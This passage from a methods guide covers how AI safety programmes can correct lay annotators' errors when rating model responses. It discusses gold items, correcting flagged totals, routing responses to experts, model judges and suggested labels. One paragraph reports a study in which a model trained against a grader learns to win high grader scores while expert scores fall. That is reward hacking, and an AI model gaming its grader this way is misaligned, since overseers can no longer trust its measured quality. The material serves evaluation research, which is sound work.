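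*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method when annotators have different patterns of error. Its weakness is that it assumes their errors are unrelated once the true answer is fixed. If most annotators think ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin, the method will treat that as the true answer and give less weight to the one annotator who knows it isn't safe.

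Gold items reduce this risk. Snow and colleagues estimated workers' error rates from items with expert labels, and votes weighted by those rates were 4.0 percentage points more accurate than plain majorities on one task and 3.4 points on another. For *VGGSounder* (2025), a test of models that process sound and video, researchers fixed the answers to gold items, used each annotator's record on them as a starting point, and gave expert annotators extra weight from the beginning. A medical programme should estimate error rates separately for each kind of fault, because someone who spots emergencies well may know nothing about drug interactions.

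### Correcting a total

Sometimes a programme only needs to know what share of a model's responses are unsafe. It can then correct the total without correcting any individual label. The share that annotators flag includes the unsafe responses they catch and the safe ones they flag by mistake:

flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging gives:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

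If labellers with 60% sensitivity and 85.7% specificity flag 34% of outputs, the implied true rate is (0.34 + 0.857 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.857 − 1), or about 43%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

The corrected figure is less precise than it looks, because the programme has only estimated the error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a margin of error for model judges that also works for people. Leaving out some small adjustments, it is:

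1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + t² × s(1 − s)/m₁) / (s + c − 1)

Here p is the flagged share of n new responses, t is the corrected rate, s is sensitivity and c is specificity. The programme estimated s from m₁ unsafe gold items and c from m₀ safe ones. With 1,000 new responses, 60 unsafe gold items and 140 safe ones, the margin is 15 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 28% to 58%. Rating unlimited new responses would reduce the margin only to 14 points, while using 240 unsafe gold items instead of 60 would reduce it to 11. Lee and colleagues suggest running a small pilot first to find out whether adding safe or unsafe items would help more.

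The programme can't use the correction to identify which responses the annotators got wrong, so the correction is useful for reporting a model's error rate but not for cleaning up labels that will train a reward model.

The correction also fails if annotators' error rates change. Suppose a new model gives dangerous advice as often as the old one, 43% of the time, but writes more smoothly, so annotators' sensitivity falls to 40%. They will flag about 25% of its responses. Correcting that figure with the old error rates gives 24%, so the new model will seem much safer than the old one.

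Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates can reverse the comparison between them. For one judge marking biology answers, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 on one model's answers but only 0.09 on another's. The correction formula divides by this value, so a low value makes any mismatch in error rates worse. When Fiedler applied one set of error rates to both models in biology, a corrected comparison confidently favoured the wrong one.

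Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works when a new batch contains a different share of unsafe responses, but only if the error rates stay the same. The safest approach is to have experts label a fresh sample from each model. The programme can then start from the share that experts flag in this sample and adjust it according to whether lay annotators flagged a larger or smaller share of the full batch than of the sample. In Fiedler's simulations, a method of this kind stayed reliable when error rates differed between models.

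### Sending some responses to experts

Routing by topic is the simplest option when the programme knows what its annotators miss. Suppose 50 of the 200 responses in the earlier example mention two or more medicines, including all 30 with dangerous interactions. If doctors rate those 50 and make no mistakes, the programme will catch 57 of the 60 unsafe responses, or 95%. If they rated a random 50 instead, it would catch about 70%. At six minutes per response, either option takes five hours of the doctors' time and costs $550 to $1,250 at Mercor's advertised rates.

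Routing by disagreement needs no list of topics, but it misses shared mistakes. If each of three annotators has a 30% chance of spotting a dangerous interaction, all three will miss it in about a third of the responses that contain one, and no expert will see those responses. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes two measures of uncertainty for panels of model judges, one based only on how evenly the votes split and another that uses Dawid and Skene's method to account for who cast each vote. Either could rank responses for expert review, but the first measure is zero for any unanimous vote, even a wrong one.

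In *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance*, Yang, Tar and colleagues (2019) tested routing difficult items to experts, using about 4,700 medical abstracts in which crowdworkers had marked descriptions of treatments. They measured a sentence's difficulty by how far the workers' labels differed from those of a program trained on other crowd labels, and trained a second program to predict this difficulty from the text. Medical experts then relabelled the 1,000 abstracts that seemed hardest and a random 1,000. The researchers used each mixture of crowd and expert labels to train a program to find descriptions of treatments.

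| Labels used for training | F1 |
|---|---|
| Crowd only | 65.3 |
| Experts on 1,000 random abstracts, crowd on the rest | 68.3 |
| Experts on the 1,000 hardest abstracts, crowd on the rest | 70.3 |
| Experts on both sets, crowd on the rest | 70.6 |

Having experts label the hardest abstracts gained two points over having them label a random set, and having them label both added almost nothing more. Disagreement among the workers correlated only weakly with difficulty (about 0.3), so a programme could look for responses where lay annotators differ from a model judge, as well as those where they differ from one another. The workers mainly erred by missing treatments, which Yang and colleagues attribute to a lack of medical knowledge. The task was marking phrases in abstracts, so applying these results to ratings of AI responses is an inference.

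Low confidence is another possible signal. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) describes a system called Trust-or-Escalate, in which cheap model judges that aren't confident enough about an item pass it to more expensive ones. With lay annotators, this works only if their confidence tracks their accuracy, and it didn't for the participants in Milička and colleagues' study who received no feedback.

Every routing rule misses something, so experts should also rate a random sample of the responses it didn't send them. If they find no serious errors in 300 such responses, the true rate among all the responses it didn't send is probably below 1%.

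### Getting more from each expert judgement

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studies how few expert judgements it takes to train a model on tasks without clear right answers. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments in AI safety. A grader based on the same small model scored the work during training. Training against this grader helps at first, but eventually the model learns to get high scores from the grader while the expert's scores fall. Ye and Benton therefore returned to the expert at intervals for written feedback on the model's latest work, updated the grader and continued training.

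The baseline for every comparison was training on the expert's own scores. Retraining the grader on the feedback achieved the full improvement with 3 times fewer expert judgements for the stories and 10 times fewer for the research plans. For the stories, about 80% of the improvement took up to 20 times fewer judgements. Changing only the grader's instructions took 30 to 50 times fewer judgements but achieved about 35% of the improvement.

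However, the "expert" was a stronger language model, Claude Opus. A human expert would tire before writing the thousands of detailed critiques that a model can. The researchers also ran each method only once or twice. Even so, the results support having experts write down their reasons. A grader trained only on the expert's scores soon became unreliable, while one trained on written feedback without scores did as well as one that had both. Choosing examples on which the grader was inconsistent or disagreed with the expert worked no better than choosing at random. This doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues' result, because Ye and Benton were choosing a few examples for the grader's instructions, not deciding which labels to correct.

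Experts are also needed to check a model judge. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, offer a way to choose which items they should rate:

1. The judge and several other models score every item.
2. The program calculates how well the judge agrees with the other models across all the items.
3. It draws 20 random subsets of the size that the experts can afford to rate.
4. It picks the subset in which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to the overall figure, and the experts rate that one.

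Across 15 sets of human ratings, this reduced the average error in estimating the judge's agreement with people by 18.7% compared with random choice. That is equivalent to needing 32.5% fewer human ratings for the same precision. In a medical example, it cut the number of ratings needed from 50 to 25, saving about $1,042, assuming five minutes per rating at $500 an hour.

The method beat random choice on average, but in only 54% of individual trials. It helped most when experts could rate just a few items. With 50 items, it did better in only about half of the trials, though its average error was still lower than random choice's in most of the settings tested. Lay annotators could take the judge's place in step 1, but nobody appears to have tested this. If the models share the annotators' blind spots, the chosen subset may contain too few of the responses that matter.

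### Model judges instead of lay annotators

A model judge's training may already cover the danger of taking ibuprofen with warfarin, and the judge costs little to run on every response. Training people costs money each time someone joins. Badawi and colleagues spent about $214 on each reviewer. Model judges also agreed with experts more closely than lay raters did in studies by Chi and colleagues and by Kumar and colleagues, though most of those lay raters had little training.

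An LLM judge can miss errors that doctors notice. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, medical experts and DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked 743 short answers as correct or incorrect against a reference answer. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.649. The judge accepted 270 answers and the experts accepted 220. A senior physician reviewed 74 of the disagreements and found that the judge relied more on overlap with the reference answer. It often missed errors elsewhere, such as a mistake in an unnecessary detail or a medical term that doesn't exist. An answer that gives the right drug and then adds a dangerous dose could pass for the same reason.

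A judge can also be too harsh, and this can depend on the language. *HealMed* (2026) compared a judge with medical experts on 45 answers in each of three languages, scored from 1 to 5.

| Language | Experts' average | Judge's average | Agreement on individual answers (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 3.84 | 3.85 | 0.77 |
| Chinese | 4.36 | 3.92 | 0.56 |
| Japanese | 4.68 | 3.93 | 0.11 |

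In Chinese and Japanese, the largest difference was on how well the answer matched the reference. This fits the Polish finding, since a judge that relies on the reference answer can also reject a good answer that differs from it. With only 15 questions per language, the exact figures are uncertain, but a programme shouldn't assume that a judge tested in one language will work in another.

The main argument for keeping lay annotators is that they can catch the judge's errors. A judge may make the same mistakes as the model it rates, especially if both come from the same developer. They can also tell better than the judge whether an answer is clear or comforting to someone like them. Neither advantage helps much if the annotators don't know the subject and the judge does.

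The programme should therefore test trained annotators and a current model judge on the same gold items, and compare their sensitivity to each kind of fault. The model may be better at catching drug interactions and the annotators better at noticing a dismissive tone, in which case each can check for the faults they detect better. For programmes with several model judges available, *Calibrate, Don't Curate* found that a limited set of expert labels is usually more useful for correcting all the judges' scores than for picking the most accurate few judges.

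### Suggested labels

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested having a model suggest a label for a person to approve. The study had 410 crowdworkers assign themes to quotes from community discussions. In the main experiment, the quotes were about Covid-19 and vaccines, and five people labelled each one. Some worked alone, while others saw GPT-4's suggestions.

| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
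|---|---|---|
| Overlap between majority labels and GPT-4's | 40% | 81–87% |
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
| GPT-4's accuracy (F1) against the majority labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The suggestions made workers more confident but not faster, although answering an extra question about the suggestions may have taken some of their time. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI made little difference to how often they accepted them. GPT-4 appeared more accurate because the people checking it had copied many of its labels.

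The themes were open to interpretation and the study had no expert labels, so we can't tell whether the suggestions made the labels better or worse. In the Skywork experiment, annotators who could consult search engines and language models produced more useful training labels. But if a model wrongly suggests that an answer about warfarin is safe and three annotators accept it, their agreement will look like three independent checks.

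Annotators should rate each response before they see any suggestion from a model, and the programme should keep both their original and final labels. A model's suggestions should never influence the labels used to test that model.

### Choosing what to do

The table applies once the programme has tried to improve its rubric and training. "Few" expert hours means enough to maintain a set of gold items, and "some" means enough to also rate perhaps a tenth to a quarter of all responses.

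| Main cause of the gap | Cost of an error | Expert hours | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Low | Few | Collect three ratings and weight them by each annotator's record on gold items |
| Carelessness | High | Some | Send a response to an expert if any one of three annotators flags it |
| Different standard | Low, and only the total matters | Few | Correct the total, using error rates measured on the current model |
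| Different standard | High | Some | Send responses that score near the cut-off to experts |
| Missing knowledge | Low | Few | Use a model judge that has done well on gold items with the same faults |
| Missing knowledge, in known topics | High | Some | Send every response on those topics to experts |
| Missing knowledge, in unknown topics | High | Some | Have experts rate a random sample to find the topics, then route by topic |
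| Missing knowledge | High | Few | Don't use lay labels to approve a model for those topics; limit its use there until experts can check it |
| Experts disagree too | Any | Any | Mark the responses as contested and report them separately |
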